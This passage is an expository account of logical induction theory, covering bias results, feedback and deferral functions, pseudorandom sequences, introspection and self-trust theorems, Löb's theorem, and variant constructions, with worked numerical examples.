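The proof shows why such weak assumptions give only a limit point. Suppose that from some day N onward the market always underprices the selected sentences by more than 20 cents on average. For each k ≥ N, a trader starts on day k and buys at most 0.1/(k+1) of a share of each selected sentence at a time, until it has bought one share in total. If it had bought from day 1, it would be sure to gain more than 20 cents once everything settled. Because it starts late and cuts its last purchase short, it gives up at most 10 cents, so it is still sure to gain at least 10 cents.

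A logical inductor cannot keep offering investments like these, by the lemma about investments that mature late. So the average underpricing can't stay above 20 cents, or any other fixed amount, forever. The same argument with selling instead of buying shows that average overpricing can't last either. As the total weight grows, each new day changes B_n by less and less, so B_n can't cross zero without coming close to it.

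This trader stops buying when its budget runs out, whatever the average bias is that day. The proof works only because it assumes underpricing on every late day. If the average shows underpricing only when taken up to certain days, the trader would have to stop on one of those days, and it can't compute which they are until the sentences' truth values are available.

### The clusters example

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which this happens. Its sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in the kth cluster is the claim that the digit of π in position Ack(k,k) is even. These positions grow so fast that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient method predicts the digits, so a sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents.

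Suppose the first four clusters come out true, false, true and false. The table shows the results for a market that always charges 50 cents. The last column gives the eventual gain or loss of a trader who buys one share of every sentence so far.

| End of cluster | Sentences so far | True so far | Frequency of truth | Bias per share | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1 | 1 | 100% | −50 cents | +$0.50 |
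| 2 (false) | 11 | 1 | 9% | +41 cents | −$4.50 |
| 3 (true) | 111 | 101 | 91% | −41 cents | +$45.50 |
| 4 (false) | 1,111 | 101 | 9% | +41 cents | −$454.50 |

Each cluster contains more than nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so its outcome largely determines the average. In this example the bias is exactly zero on days 2, 20 and 202, as the average moves from one extreme to the other, and it is zero again on day 2,020 if the fifth cluster is true. Zero is therefore a limit point of the bias, as the theorem requires, but the market looks badly calibrated on most days.

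The trader in the last column does not exploit this market, because its losses grow along with its gains. A trader that limits itself to one unsettled share can buy at most one share in a cluster that takes a long time to settle, so it makes a series of even bets at fair prices and has no reliable profit.

No market could avoid these swings without predicting the digits. Suppose a cluster turns out true but its average price is 50 cents or less, so the market underprices it by an average of at least 50 cents a share. Since the cluster makes up at least nine tenths of the sentences, it adds at least 45 cents to the average underpricing, and the earlier sentences can offset at most 10 cents. The bias at the end of the cluster is therefore at least 35 cents in size. The same holds if the cluster turns out false and its average price is 50 cents or more. To keep the bias near zero, the market's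 average price would have to be above 50 cents in true clusters and below 50 cents in false ones, with only finitely many exceptions.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies the same difficulty with fair coins instead of digits of π. A forecaster must predict the kth coin 10^(k−1) times before seeing it. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25 per prediction if the penalty is the squared error. A "gambler" who always forecasts heads with certainty has a penalty of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. The latest coin accounts for most of the predictions so far, so it largely determines the gambler's average penalty. After heads, that average is at most about 0.1, much better than 0.25, and after tails it is much worse. An algorithm that ranks forecasters by their average penalty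 would therefore keep switching which of the two it ranks higher.

Giving later predictions less weight can make each cluster count about equally, but Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor point out that the same weights fail if the kth coin repeats 10^(10^k) times instead. They add that adjusting the weights to each environment presupposes the answer. They instead compare two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one is known, so the gambler can no longer win thousands of bets on a single toss.

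### The feedback condition

Unbiasedness From Feedback (Theorem 4.3.8) applies this idea to markets. It covers weightings that give weight only to the sentences for a sparse series of days, f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. The bias on these sentences converges to zero if the truth of each one can be computed before the next day in the series.

The theorem contains four time limits. The first two are the ones in the recurring theorems.

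| What has a time limit | The limit | What remains unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the sentence φ_n | Polynomial in n | How long φ_n takes to prove or refute |
| Writing the weight w_n | Polynomial in n | How long the prices in the formula take to compute |
| Finding the selected day f(n) | Polynomial in f(n) | How far apart the selected days are |
| Deciding the sentence for day f(n) | A constant times f(n+1) steps | How late the deductive process settles it |

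The third limit makes f a deferral function, provided that f(n) is also greater than n. This limit lets an efficient program recognize a selected day when it comes. On day m, the program can compute f on each of the first m inputs, allowing each run a number of steps polynomial in m, and check whether any run outputs m. If m is a selected day, one of the runs will output m within the allowed steps.

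For example, suppose it takes 2^m steps to decide the sentence for day m, and the selected days are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, each 2 to the power of the one before. The sentence for day 4 takes 16 steps, so a program can decide it within the allowance for day 16. The sentence for day 16 takes 65,536 steps, which matches the next selected day. The condition holds for the whole series, and the market's average bias on these sentences goes to zero.

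If every day were selected, the condition would fail. The answer for day 16 would be due on day 17 but would take 65,536 steps to compute, and the shortfall would grow exponentially. Selecting only days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on would also fail, because deciding the sentence for day m would take time exponential in m, while the next selected day is only 2m.

The days can be closer together than in the first example, because the proof requires only an answer within time polynomial in f(n+1). With a limit of n¹⁰ steps on day n, a program could decide the sentence for day 100 by day 1,024, since 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰. Each day's number must still be exponential in the previous one.

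One can choose one sentence from each of a very sparse series of clusters, leaving enough time between them to compute each digit. The market's average bias on those sentences converges to zero, even though its bias over all the sentences keeps oscillating. But with positions as large as Ack(k,k), the second or third selected day may already be unimaginably late.

### Where the proof needs the answer

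Suppose the market's bias on the selected sentences falls below some fixed negative level infinitely often. The proof, in Appendix D of the 2016 paper, uses a trader that starts with an imaginary dollar. On each selected day, the trader buys a number of shares equal to a small fraction of its current wealth times the weight of that day's sentence. On the next selected day, it sells them at the market price and adds the gain or loss to its wealth.

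If the fraction is a tenth, the price is 50 cents and the weight is 1, a trader with $1 buys a tenth of a share for 5 cents. If the sentence is true and the market has learned this by the next selected day, the trader sells for about 10 cents and has $1.05. If the sentence is false, the trader has about 95 cents. Over a hundred bets, the trader's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.05⁶⁰ × 0.95⁴⁰ = 2.4 if 60 of the sentences are true, and shrinks by about 12% if only 50 are. Because the trader never stakes more than a fraction of what it has, it can't lose more than its original dollar.

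The trader gains only if the price moves to the right value before the trader sells, and the proof needs the answer in time to show that it does. Consider a sequence of sentences whose member for day f(n+1) is the sentence for day f(n) if that sentence is true, and its negation otherwise. On all other days, the member is "1+1=2". The feedback condition lets a program find the right answer by day f(n+1), so it can write this sequence in polynomial time. All the members are theorems, so by Provability Induction their prices approach $1. On each selected day, the price of the previous selected sentence must therefore be close to $1 if it is true and close to $0 if it is false.

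The trader that buys and resells does not have to compute any answers itself, because other efficient traders could profit if the price were still wrong on the resale day, and a logical inductor must not be exploitable by them either. The deductive process can settle the sentence a trillion days after the resale day, as long as an efficient program could have worked out the answer.

If the answer took too long, nobody could write this sequence in time, and the resale price might still be 50 cents. The trader would get its money back but gain nothing from the bias. If it waited longer to sell, it would have to skip later selected days or hold many unsettled bets at once, as in the clusters example.

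Because the trader's gains multiply, the proof measures the logarithm of its wealth. Write the fraction it stakes as ε. If the average underpricing up to some day is u, the logarithm is at least

ε × (total weight so far) × (u − 2ε) − C,

where C is a constant that covers early days when resale prices were still far from the truth. One of the two ε terms allows for small errors in later resale prices, and the other for the growth that the trader loses through ups and downs. If u exceeds 3ε infinitely often, the trader's wealth has no upper bound, because the total weight goes to infinity. It does not matter if the bias disappears for a while and the trader loses some of its gains. For this reason the theorem excludes even recurring bias, and the bias converges to zero instead of merely having zero as a limit point.

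### Sequences that look random

If a sequence shows no usable pattern except an overall frequency, each price, and not just the average, approaches that frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences converges to p under every market-generable divergent weighting. By Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies (Theorem 4.4.2), if an e.c. sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of φ_n on day n approaches p. For instance, if the fraction of 7s among the digits of π in positions Ack(n,n) converges to a tenth under every such weighting, the day-n price of the claim that the Ack(n,n)th digit is a 7 approaches 10 cents.

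The trader described earlier, which buys such sentences below 8 cents, would exploit a market whose price repeatedly fell too low. It doesn't need feedback by any particular day because it can wait for each share to settle. Provability Induction is the special case where every sentence is true and p is 100%.

"Random" here describes what the weightings can detect, not how the truth values arose; the digits of π, for example, are completely determined. The definition also depends on the market, since weightings can use its prices. Suppose a market runs long enough to compute each digit before setting that day's prices, and charges 99 cents for the true sentences and 1 cent for the false ones. The weighting that picks out prices above 50 cents selects only true sentences. The sequence is not pseudorandom relative to this market, so the theorem does not imply that its prices approach 10 cents,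 which would be less accurate.

A definition that tested only efficiently computable selections, without prices, would count the digits as random even for a market that had already computed them, and the theorem would then be false for that market. Garrabrant and colleagues informally describe the requirement as looking random to every reasoner with the same running time as the inductor. The formal definition replaces that running time with access to the inductor's prices.

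In earlier work, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had no satisfactory definition of randomness for forecasters with limited resources, but they suggested basing one on Per Martin-Löf's definition for unlimited computation. A sequence would be random relative to a class of forecasters if it had every property that random sequences have with probability 1 and that one of those forecasters could check. The definition in the logical induction paper uses only one kind of property, the frequency of truth in a selected group. Its traders need only that frequency to set a price.

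The clusters are not pseudorandom under this first definition, because the fraction of true sentences does not converge when every weight is 1. Theorem 4.4.5 covers them by restricting the test to weightings that are f-patient for a chosen deferral function f. A weighting is f-patient if its total weight from day n to day f(n) never exceeds some constant. For the clusters, f(n) = 10n is enough, because a cluster that starts on day n ends by day 10n. An f-patient weighting can therefore give only a limited total weight to each cluster, however many sentences it contains.

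If each cluster in the earlier example has a total weight of 1, the frequency of truth after each of the four clusters changes from 100%, 9%, 91% and 9% to 100%, 50%, 67% and 50%. If the digits continue to behave like fair coin tosses under every such weighting, the frequency converges to 50%. The theorem then implies that the price of the nth sentence approaches 50 cents on day n. A logical inductor thus learns the right price for the clusters, even though its bias over all of them never converges.

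The trader in this proof counts a share as open if it might be unsettled or if its deferral day has not yet arrived. It never holds more than one open share in total, so its purchases are f-patient. Following this rule requires checking on day n whether f(i) is later than n for each earlier day i, which the time limit on deferral functions makes possible. The theorem also lets the right probability vary from day to day, if traders can write it as an efficient formula in the market's prices. For example, the sentences in a sequence might be true 90% of the time when the price of a related sentence is high and 20% of the time when it is low.

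### Biases that can persist

An unbiased market in this sense can still misprice every sentence. If half the sentences are true in an unpredictable order, a price of 50 cents is off by 50 cents every time, but the errors cancel in every group that a permitted weighting can pick out.

The errors cancel separately for each weighting, and no single date works for all weightings. Suppose the market prices a million such sentences at 50 cents. Some market-generable weighting has a table of the true ones in its program, gives weight only to those for the first million days, and selects every sentence afterward. If half the sentences are true, the bias on day 1,000,000 is 50 cents in size. Even if the later errors cancel perfectly, the bias doesn't fall to one cent until day 25,500,000. A weighting with a longer table can delay this past any given date.

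In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant objects that the paper's results show only that patterns will eventually hold, which is little evidence that they will hold within a reasonable time. Another replies that it is unreasonable to expect a common deadline for all traders, because a trader can have any number of hard facts written into it. They add that a single efficient trader can enforce a polynomially growing set of statistical patterns, so the market must eventually conform to many of them at once. This answers the worry that the market learns only one pattern at a time, but it doesn't limit how long learning any of them could take.

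Other biases can last forever because only slower methods can detect them. Suppose prg(n) is always 0 or 1, takes 2ⁿ steps to compute, and behaves like a fair coin toss under every market-generable weighting. The price of "prg(n)=0" on day n then approaches 50 cents. Someone with exponential time could run prg, select the inputs on which it outputs 0, and find that the market underprices each corresponding sentence by about 50 cents. The criterion permits this bias because no efficient program can make that selection, even using the market's prices.

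The feedback theorem does not remove this bias either. On the sparse days in the earlier example, a program can find out whether the previous selected sentence was true, but not whether the current one is. Past answers can correct an average price that is too high or too low, but they can't identify which of the new sentences are true if the outcomes follow no efficiently computable pattern.

The bias is in the price of the nth sentence on day n. As with other slow sequences, a logical inductor learns the answers later, here by about day 2ⁿ. More generally, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* explains that a logical inductor's prices on a suitable sparse series of days form an inductor that slower traders cannot exploit either. On those later days, the prices have no lasting bias of this kind on selections that take exponential time to write.

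## Self-knowledge and self-trust

A logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices, such as "φ costs more than 70 cents on day 1,000". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns its own current prices, and that these prices already reflect its expected future prices. They call the strongest of these results self-trust.

A sentence about a future price can be quick to write even if the price is very slow to compute. The polynomial time limit applies only to writing the sentence. For example, "P_{2ⁿ}(φ_n) > 0.7" means that the price of φ_n on day 2ⁿ will be more than 70 cents. Writing it requires only the market's program, the formula 2ⁿ, the number 0.7 and φ_n. The market's program has a fixed length, so if φ_n is short, the sentence for n = 1,000 is hardly longer than the one for n = 10, although nobody could ever compute the prices for day 2^1,000. Similarly,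 "prg(n)=0" is quick to write even if prg is a slow program.

### Introspection

Let φ_1, φ_2, ... be an e.c. sequence of sentences, and let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n", which states that today's price of φ_n lies in a certain range. The ends of the range may be fixed numbers or efficient formulas in the market's prices. Choose any e.c. sequence of positive margins δ_n that shrink to zero. By Introspection (Theorem 4.11.1), there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

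- if P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n
- if P_n(φ_n) is outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

When the price of φ_n is clearly inside the range, the market assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that the price is inside, and when the price is clearly outside, it assigns that statement a probability near 0.

The trader that enforces this does not compute any prices. Suppose the range is 70 to 80 cents, φ_n costs 75 cents, and ψ_n costs 60. The trader's order is a formula that uses the price of φ_n to set how much of ψ_n to buy: nothing at 70 cents or less, a full share between 71 and 79 cents, and nothing at 80 cents or more. Whenever the trader buys anything, ψ_n is true, so a full share bought at 60 cents gains 40 cents once it settles. With the usual limit on unsettled shares, the trader would exploit a market that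 kept making this mistake.

The theorem guarantees nothing about prices within δ_n of either end of the range, because the formula has to change gradually there. It therefore doesn't cover the sentences χ_n, whose prices stay extremely close to their own threshold. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a single sentence on a single day because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the market may not yet have learned how ψ_n relates to φ_n and to its own program.

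### Expected future prices

The results about later days use expected values. The expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 can be worked out from the probabilities that it exceeds each level, and on day n the market uses n levels:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + ... + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

If the market is certain that X is 0.63, then on day 10 seven of the ten sentences cost $1 and the other three cost nothing, so the expected value is 0.7. On day 100 the expected value is 0.63. X can be any formula that the theory proves defines exactly one number. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a formula a logically uncertain variable. Examples include the fraction of ones in a slow program's output and a future price.

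Ordinary probability theory already requires a kind of trust in future beliefs. Suppose a detective thinks that a fingerprint test is equally likely to raise the probability of a suspect's guilt to 90% or to lower it to 10%. The detective must then give guilt a probability of 50% today, because today's probability has to be the average of the probabilities that may follow. A logical inductor meets a similar condition, although its prices change because of computation as well as new evidence. Let f(n) be a day later than n, chosen by a rule that meets a condition described below, and let "≈" mean that the difference goes to zero as n grows. Then:

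- E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n)") (Expected Future Expectations, Theorem 4.12.1)
- P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)") (No Expected Net Update, Theorem 4.12.2).

The first line means that the market's expected value for X_n today is close to what it expects its expected value to be on day f(n). The second line means the same for the price of a sentence. For example, suppose prg(n) takes 2ⁿ steps to compute, and the market's prices already reflect that it will have the output by day 4ⁿ. The price of "prg(n)=0" on that day will be close to $1 or $0. If the market assigns 70% probability to a price near $1, it must already price the sentence at about 70 cents.

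### Deferral functions

The rule f must be a deferral function, as in the feedback theorem. This means that f(n) is greater than n and that some program computes f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The time allowed depends on the output rather than the input, so f(n) may take a long time to compute when it is a distant day. The function f(n) = 2ⁿ qualifies because writing 2ⁿ in binary takes about n steps. Even a program that counted up to 2ⁿ one by one would be fast enough.

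Suppose bit(n) is either 0 or 1 and can be computed in 2ⁿ steps but no fewer. The function f(n) = n + 1 + bit(n) is not a deferral function. Its value is at most n + 2, so a program would have to compute it in time polynomial in n, and 2ⁿ steps are too many. But f(n) = 2ⁿ + bit(n) is one, because its value is at least 2ⁿ, which leaves enough time to compute the bit.

A deferral function's value f(n) may take too long to compute on day n. Suppose a machine starts running prg on input n on day n, performs one step a day, and finishes on day f(n). If prg always finishes, f is a deferral function, because simulating the run and counting its steps takes time polynomial in the number of steps. The market's price for φ_n on day n is then close to the expected value, on day n, of its price on day f(n), even if no efficient method can predict f(n).

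A deferral function can also grow as fast as any computable function. For any computable function g, the sum of n, g(n) and the time it takes to compute g(n) is a deferral function at least as large as g.

### Why efficient programs must recognize the later day

The condition matters when day f(n) arrives. Writing the sentences quickly doesn't require it, because for any computable f, "P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > 0.7" can contain a program for f instead of the value of f(n).

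Suppose φ_n costs 40 cents on day n, but the market's expectation that day for its price on day f(n) is 50 cents. A trader can buy a share of φ_n for 40 cents and sell a claim on its future price for 50, which leaves 10 cents in cash. The claim is a bundle of 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > 0", "P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > 1/n" and so on. On day f(n), φ_n has some price q. If the market accurately prices sentences about its own prices that day, the bundle also costs about q. The trader can then sell the share, buy back the bundle, and keep about 10 cents whatever q is, without waiting for φ_n to settle.

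For this to work, the prices of the share and the bundle on day f(n) must converge as n grows. Appendix F of the 2016 paper ensures this with a new sequence of sentences. The sentence for day m is φ_n if m = f(n), and a fixed falsehood otherwise. The results about present prices apply to this sequence because a program can write it in polynomial time. On each day m, the program can check whether m is a value of f, just as it can identify the selected days in the feedback theorem. With f(n) = 2ⁿ, for example, the program finds on day 1,024 that f(10) = 1,024 and writes φ_10.

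The proof then uses a version of Preemptive Learning for expected values (Theorem 4.8.13). Since the gap between φ_n and its expected future price is sure to close by day f(n), it must already be close to zero on day n. The trader behind this theorem only waits for the gap to close, without identifying day f(n). The gap must close because other efficient traders can identify day f(n) and correct the prices then.

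The conclusion can fail without the condition. Suppose φ_n looks like a fair coin toss and takes 2ⁿ steps to decide. The deductive process releases the answer on day n + 2, and the market prices φ_n at 50 cents until then and correctly from then on. A logical inductor can behave this way, because nobody can profit from trading a settled share at its true value. Let f(n) = n + 1 + bit(n), where bit(n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. If φ_n is true, f(n) is n + 2 and the price on that day is $1, but if φ_n is false, f(n) is n + 1 and the price is still 50 cents. The price on day f(n) therefore averages 75 cents, while the price on day n is 50 cents.

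The 25-cent gap is not a pricing error, since 75 cents is a fair value for the later price. The rule f chooses the day with the better price using information unavailable to the market. To profit from the gap, a trader would have to sell its share of φ_n on day n + 1 if the sentence is false and keep it if the sentence is true, but it does not have time to determine whether φ_n is true.

### A future price above 95 cents

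No Expected Net Update concerns only the average future price. Self-Trust (Theorem 4.12.4) concerns the cases in which the future price turns out to be high. Let 1(φ_n) be a variable that equals 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Let Ind(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n) be a variable that equals 1 if the future price is clearly above a threshold p_n and 0 if it is not above p_n, with a gradual change in between. Then

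E_n("1(φ_n) × Ind(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n)") ≳ p_n × E_n("Ind(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n)"),

where "≳" means that the left side may fall short of the right side only by an amount that goes to zero as n grows. The threshold may itself be an efficient formula in the market's prices, such as today's price of φ_n plus 10 cents.

Suppose the market assigns 20% probability to its future price for φ_n being above 95 cents. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, so the market must assign at least about 19% to the future price being above 95 cents and φ_n being true. Conditional on the future price being that high, the market's probability for φ_n is therefore at least about 0.19/0.20 = 95%.

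The market may assign φ_n a low probability today. Suppose φ_n costs 25 cents and the market gives a 20% chance that its future price will be above 95 cents. That case accounts for at least about 19 of the 25 cents. The other 80% of cases account for at most about 6 cents, so φ_n is true in at most about 7.5% of them.

If the market on day n gave a 20% chance that φ_n's price on day f(n) would be above 95 cents, but only a 10% chance that this would happen and φ_n was true, a trader could make an easy profit. The trader buys one share of the claim that both hold for 10 cents and sells 0.95 of a share of the claim that the price will be above 95 cents for 19 cents, keeping 9 cents. On day f(n), the market's prices reflect whether φ_n's price is above 95 cents, unless it is extremely close to 95 cents, and the trader closes both positions.

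| Price of φ_n on day f(n) | Trader sells the first share for | Trader buys back the 0.95 share for | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 0 cents | 0 cents | 9 cents |
| 97 cents | 97 cents | 95 cents | 11 cents |
| 99 cents | 99 cents | 95 cents | 13 cents |

The trader gains at least 9 cents in every case without knowing whether φ_n is true. No efficient trader can do this forever against a logical inductor, so the first share's price must rise to about 19 cents or the second's must fall.

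The theorem's error term is absolute, so the theorem constrains the market little when a high future price is improbable. If the market gives that event a probability of 1/n, both sides of the inequality go to zero. The market could then assign φ_n probability zero conditional on that event without violating the theorem.

### Why the threshold is gradual

The variable Ind rises gradually with the price, like the weights in the calibration theorems. With a threshold of 95 cents and a width of one cent, it rises from 0 at 95 cents to 1 at 96. A sharp threshold would make the theorem false, because some sentences refer to their own future price.

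Let φ_n be the sentence "P_{f(n)}(φ_n) < 0.5". On day f(n), this sentence behaves like χ_n: its price is extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents it is on. By No Expected Net Update, today's price of φ_n is also about 50 cents, and so is the price of its negation, which says that the future price will be at least 50 cents. A sharp version of self-trust would require the market to assign a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% to φ_n being true while its future price is at least 50 cents. But these two claims contradict each other, so the market correctly learns to assign their combination a probability close to 0%.

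The gradual version avoids this conflict. Suppose the threshold is 50 cents and the width is one cent. The future price exceeds 50 cents by far less than one cent, if at all, so Ind and both sides of the inequality are close to zero. If the threshold is 48 cents instead, Ind is 1 whether the future price falls just above or just below 50 cents. The theorem then requires only that today's price of φ_n be at least about 48 cents, which holds because that price is about 50 cents.

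Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) describe this as limited-precision access to the future self's beliefs. The market's probability for φ_n is close to zero given that the sentence's future price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 50% given only that the price will be very close to 50 cents. A logical inductor can therefore correctly disagree with its future self about a paradoxical sentence and still trust its future self on questions that don't depend on such fine distinctions.

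### What kind of trust this is

These theorems relate some of today's prices to others. They do not show that future prices will be accurate. A market that prices every sentence at 50 cents every day is not a logical inductor, but it satisfies No Expected Net Update exactly, because its expected value for any future price is 50 cents. It also satisfies the inequality in the self-trust theorem, because the left side is 0.5 and the right side is p_n × 0.5. It fails Introspection, because it assigns only 50% probability to the claim that a sentence it prices at 50 cents is priced between 40 and 60 cents. A logical inductor's future prices deserve trust because of the separate guarantees on learning and calibration.

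Like the other timely guarantees, this trust is asymptotic and concerns sequences of sentences. On any particular day, a logical inductor's expected price for a sentence tomorrow may therefore be twice today's price.

The results hold because efficient traders can't profit from distrust, so they don't rule out a discrepancy that only a slower method could find. For example, on day n the market might price φ_n at 50 cents, and its expected price for day f(n) might also be 50 cents. Someone with enough time to run the market's program on day n could see that the price on day f(n) will be 99 cents.

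Finally, the future self in these theorems is the output of the market's program. If someone tampers with a computer running the program, the figures it displays may differ from P_{f(n)}(φ_n), and the theorems do not apply to those figures.

### Proof systems and their own proofs

A system that reasons only by proof cannot trust itself in a comparable way. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. To trust its own proofs of a sentence φ, Peano arithmetic would have to prove "if φ is provable in Peano arithmetic, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can also prove φ. Gödel's result is the special case where φ is "1+1=3". Because Peano arithmetic proves that 1+1=3 is false, proving the conditional would amount to proving that "1+1=3" has no proof, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

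This matters for an agent that must decide whether to rely on its own later reasoning. The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarizes a 2013 result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which one agent trusts another if it can formally prove that the other's conclusions will be true. By Löb's theorem, an agent can have this kind of trust only in agents whose reasoning systems are strictly weaker than its own, so it cannot trust a future self that reasons as it does now. Adding the missing trust as an axiom does not help because, as one participant notes in the post's discussion, this produces a new system that trusts the old one but still does not trust itself.

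Gödel's theorem still applies to a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. But for any computable function g, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no contradiction has a proof of g(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows (Theorem 4.9.2). The reasoning is the same as for programs that never halt. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result unimpressive on its own, because a reasoner could achieve it by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. A logical inductor does better, because for any e.c. sequence of inconsistent theories, the day-n price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

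Self-trust avoids Löb's theorem because it is a weaker claim than proof-based trust, which would require that every sentence the system proves is true. A logical inductor's self-trust requires only that a sentence with a high future price is probably true, with a gradual threshold and an error that vanishes in the limit. This allows the market to be right about paradoxical sentences.

### Trusting a future self to act

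An agent that trusts its future beliefs may still disapprove of its future choices. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity. They discuss counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

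Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying loses $10, so an agent that decides by its current beliefs refuses. Its earlier self would agree with the later belief that the coin landed heads, but would still prefer that the later self pay.

Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. They sketch proofs that an agent following this theory never strictly prefers to modify itself, given certain assumptions about the agent and its environment. They consider one of these assumptions too strong, namely that the agent can estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move.

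They take logical induction as their starting point for a more realistic theory, but conclude that it "does not give us everything we need". One difficulty is that an updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything.

Sentence length is another difficulty for an updateless agent, which has to consider the different states of belief it might reach later. The sentence "P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > 0.7" is short because it uses a program to refer to a single future price. A sentence that gives a possible value for every price on a future day's list is far longer than any sentence the market currently prices. The self-trust theorems establish trust in individual future prices, but the agent needs probabilities for whole lists of them.

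The agent must also judge what would happen if it took each available action. If the agent is a deterministic program, the theory may eventually refute any claim that it takes an action other than the one it does take. Such a claim then has a limiting probability of zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor's probabilities conditional on it are reasonable.

Demski and colleagues report partial progress. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified logical induction so that it also gives coherent probabilities to sentences too large for the market to price. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier added conditions that allow a version of updateless decision theory. Demski and colleagues consider that version unsatisfactory, and it did not lead to a proof that an agent using it would leave itself unmodified. They conjecture that further conditions on the probabilities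 of large sentences would make such a proof possible.

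## Other time limits and cheaper methods

The traders' time limit does not have to be polynomial. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their method needs only a way to list possible patterns (the traders) and a way to list provable sentences (the deductive process). One can therefore allow slower traders to get a stronger inductor, or weaken the requirement in the hope of getting a faster reasoner.

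Polynomial time is still the usual choice. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), defines logical induction by polynomial-time traders with bounded risk. Levine suggests using logical induction when two programs can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. Each program would use the price of "the other program cooperates" as its degree of confidence in that statement before it has a proof.

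### What traders see and how they order

Some of the variations that Garrabrant and colleagues list keep the time limit but change which orders traders may place. A stricter version would allow only orders whose graphs consist of straight segments. A looser one would let a trader name a range of trades it is willing to make at a given price. For example, the abrupt trader buys a share of χ below 50 cents and sells one above. If it accepts anything between these two trades at exactly 50 cents, its order no longer has a jump, and the market can set that price and trade nothing.

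Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's, covers ranges of this kind. The forum post *bounded oracle induction* starts from this connection and rebuilds logical induction with a bounded reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. In the original theory, a trader's program outputs a formula and LIA evaluates it later, but the rebuilt version removes the distinction between program and formula.

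In another variation, traders have no direct access to prices and can only draw random truth values for a sentence, each true with probability equal to the sentence's price. A trader's chance of buying then changes gradually with the price, even without a continuity rule. For example, a trader that draws three values for χ and buys if at least two are false will buy with probability 50% when the price is 50 cents and about 51.5% when it is 49 cents. Because the trades are random, the criterion would require that, with probability 1, such traders fail to exploit the market.

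One can also change how the market enforces logic. The 2016 definition lets traders bet on every combination of sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and values their holdings in every plausible world. According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft used exchange rules instead. For example, a trader with one share of φ and one share of its negation can exchange both with the market maker for $1. If the two shares cost 40 and 50 cents, a trader can buy both and gain 10 cents without waiting for a proof. Similar rules cover the other connectives.

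### Reading a market on sparse days

Any logical inductor, which is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, contains a market that no exponential-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant proved this in the Alignment Forum post on other complexity classes. On day n, the second market uses the logical inductor's prices and deductive process from day 2^(2ⁿ), so it uses only days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Exponential time here means at most c × 2^(n^c) steps on day n, for some constant c.

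The proof turns any exponential-time trader that exploits the sparse market into a polynomial-time trader that exploits the original one. On day m, the new trader checks whether m has the form 2^(2ⁿ), which is easy because such a number in binary is a 1 followed by 2ⁿ zeros. If so, it runs the old trader's program for day n and copies its order, adjusting the dates of the prices. Otherwise, it does nothing. On day 65,536, for example, it copies the order for day 4, and a reference to the price on day 3 becomes a reference to the price on day 256.

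The copying fits within polynomial time because the day numbers grow so fast. If the old trader takes 2^(n²) steps, its third order takes 512 steps and falls on day 256, but from the fourth order on, the number of steps never exceeds the day's number. If it takes 2^(n¹⁰) steps, the 58th order is the last to take more steps than its day's number. A large enough constant in the polynomial bound covers these early days. The same reasoning works for a trader that takes 2^(n^c) steps, for any c, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows n^c.

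On the selected days, the two traders have the same net worth in the same plausible worlds. Between those days, the new trader's holdings don't change and the deductive process can only rule out worlds, so the trader's largest possible loss can't grow. The new trader's net worth is therefore bounded below but not above, which is impossible if the original market is a logical inductor.

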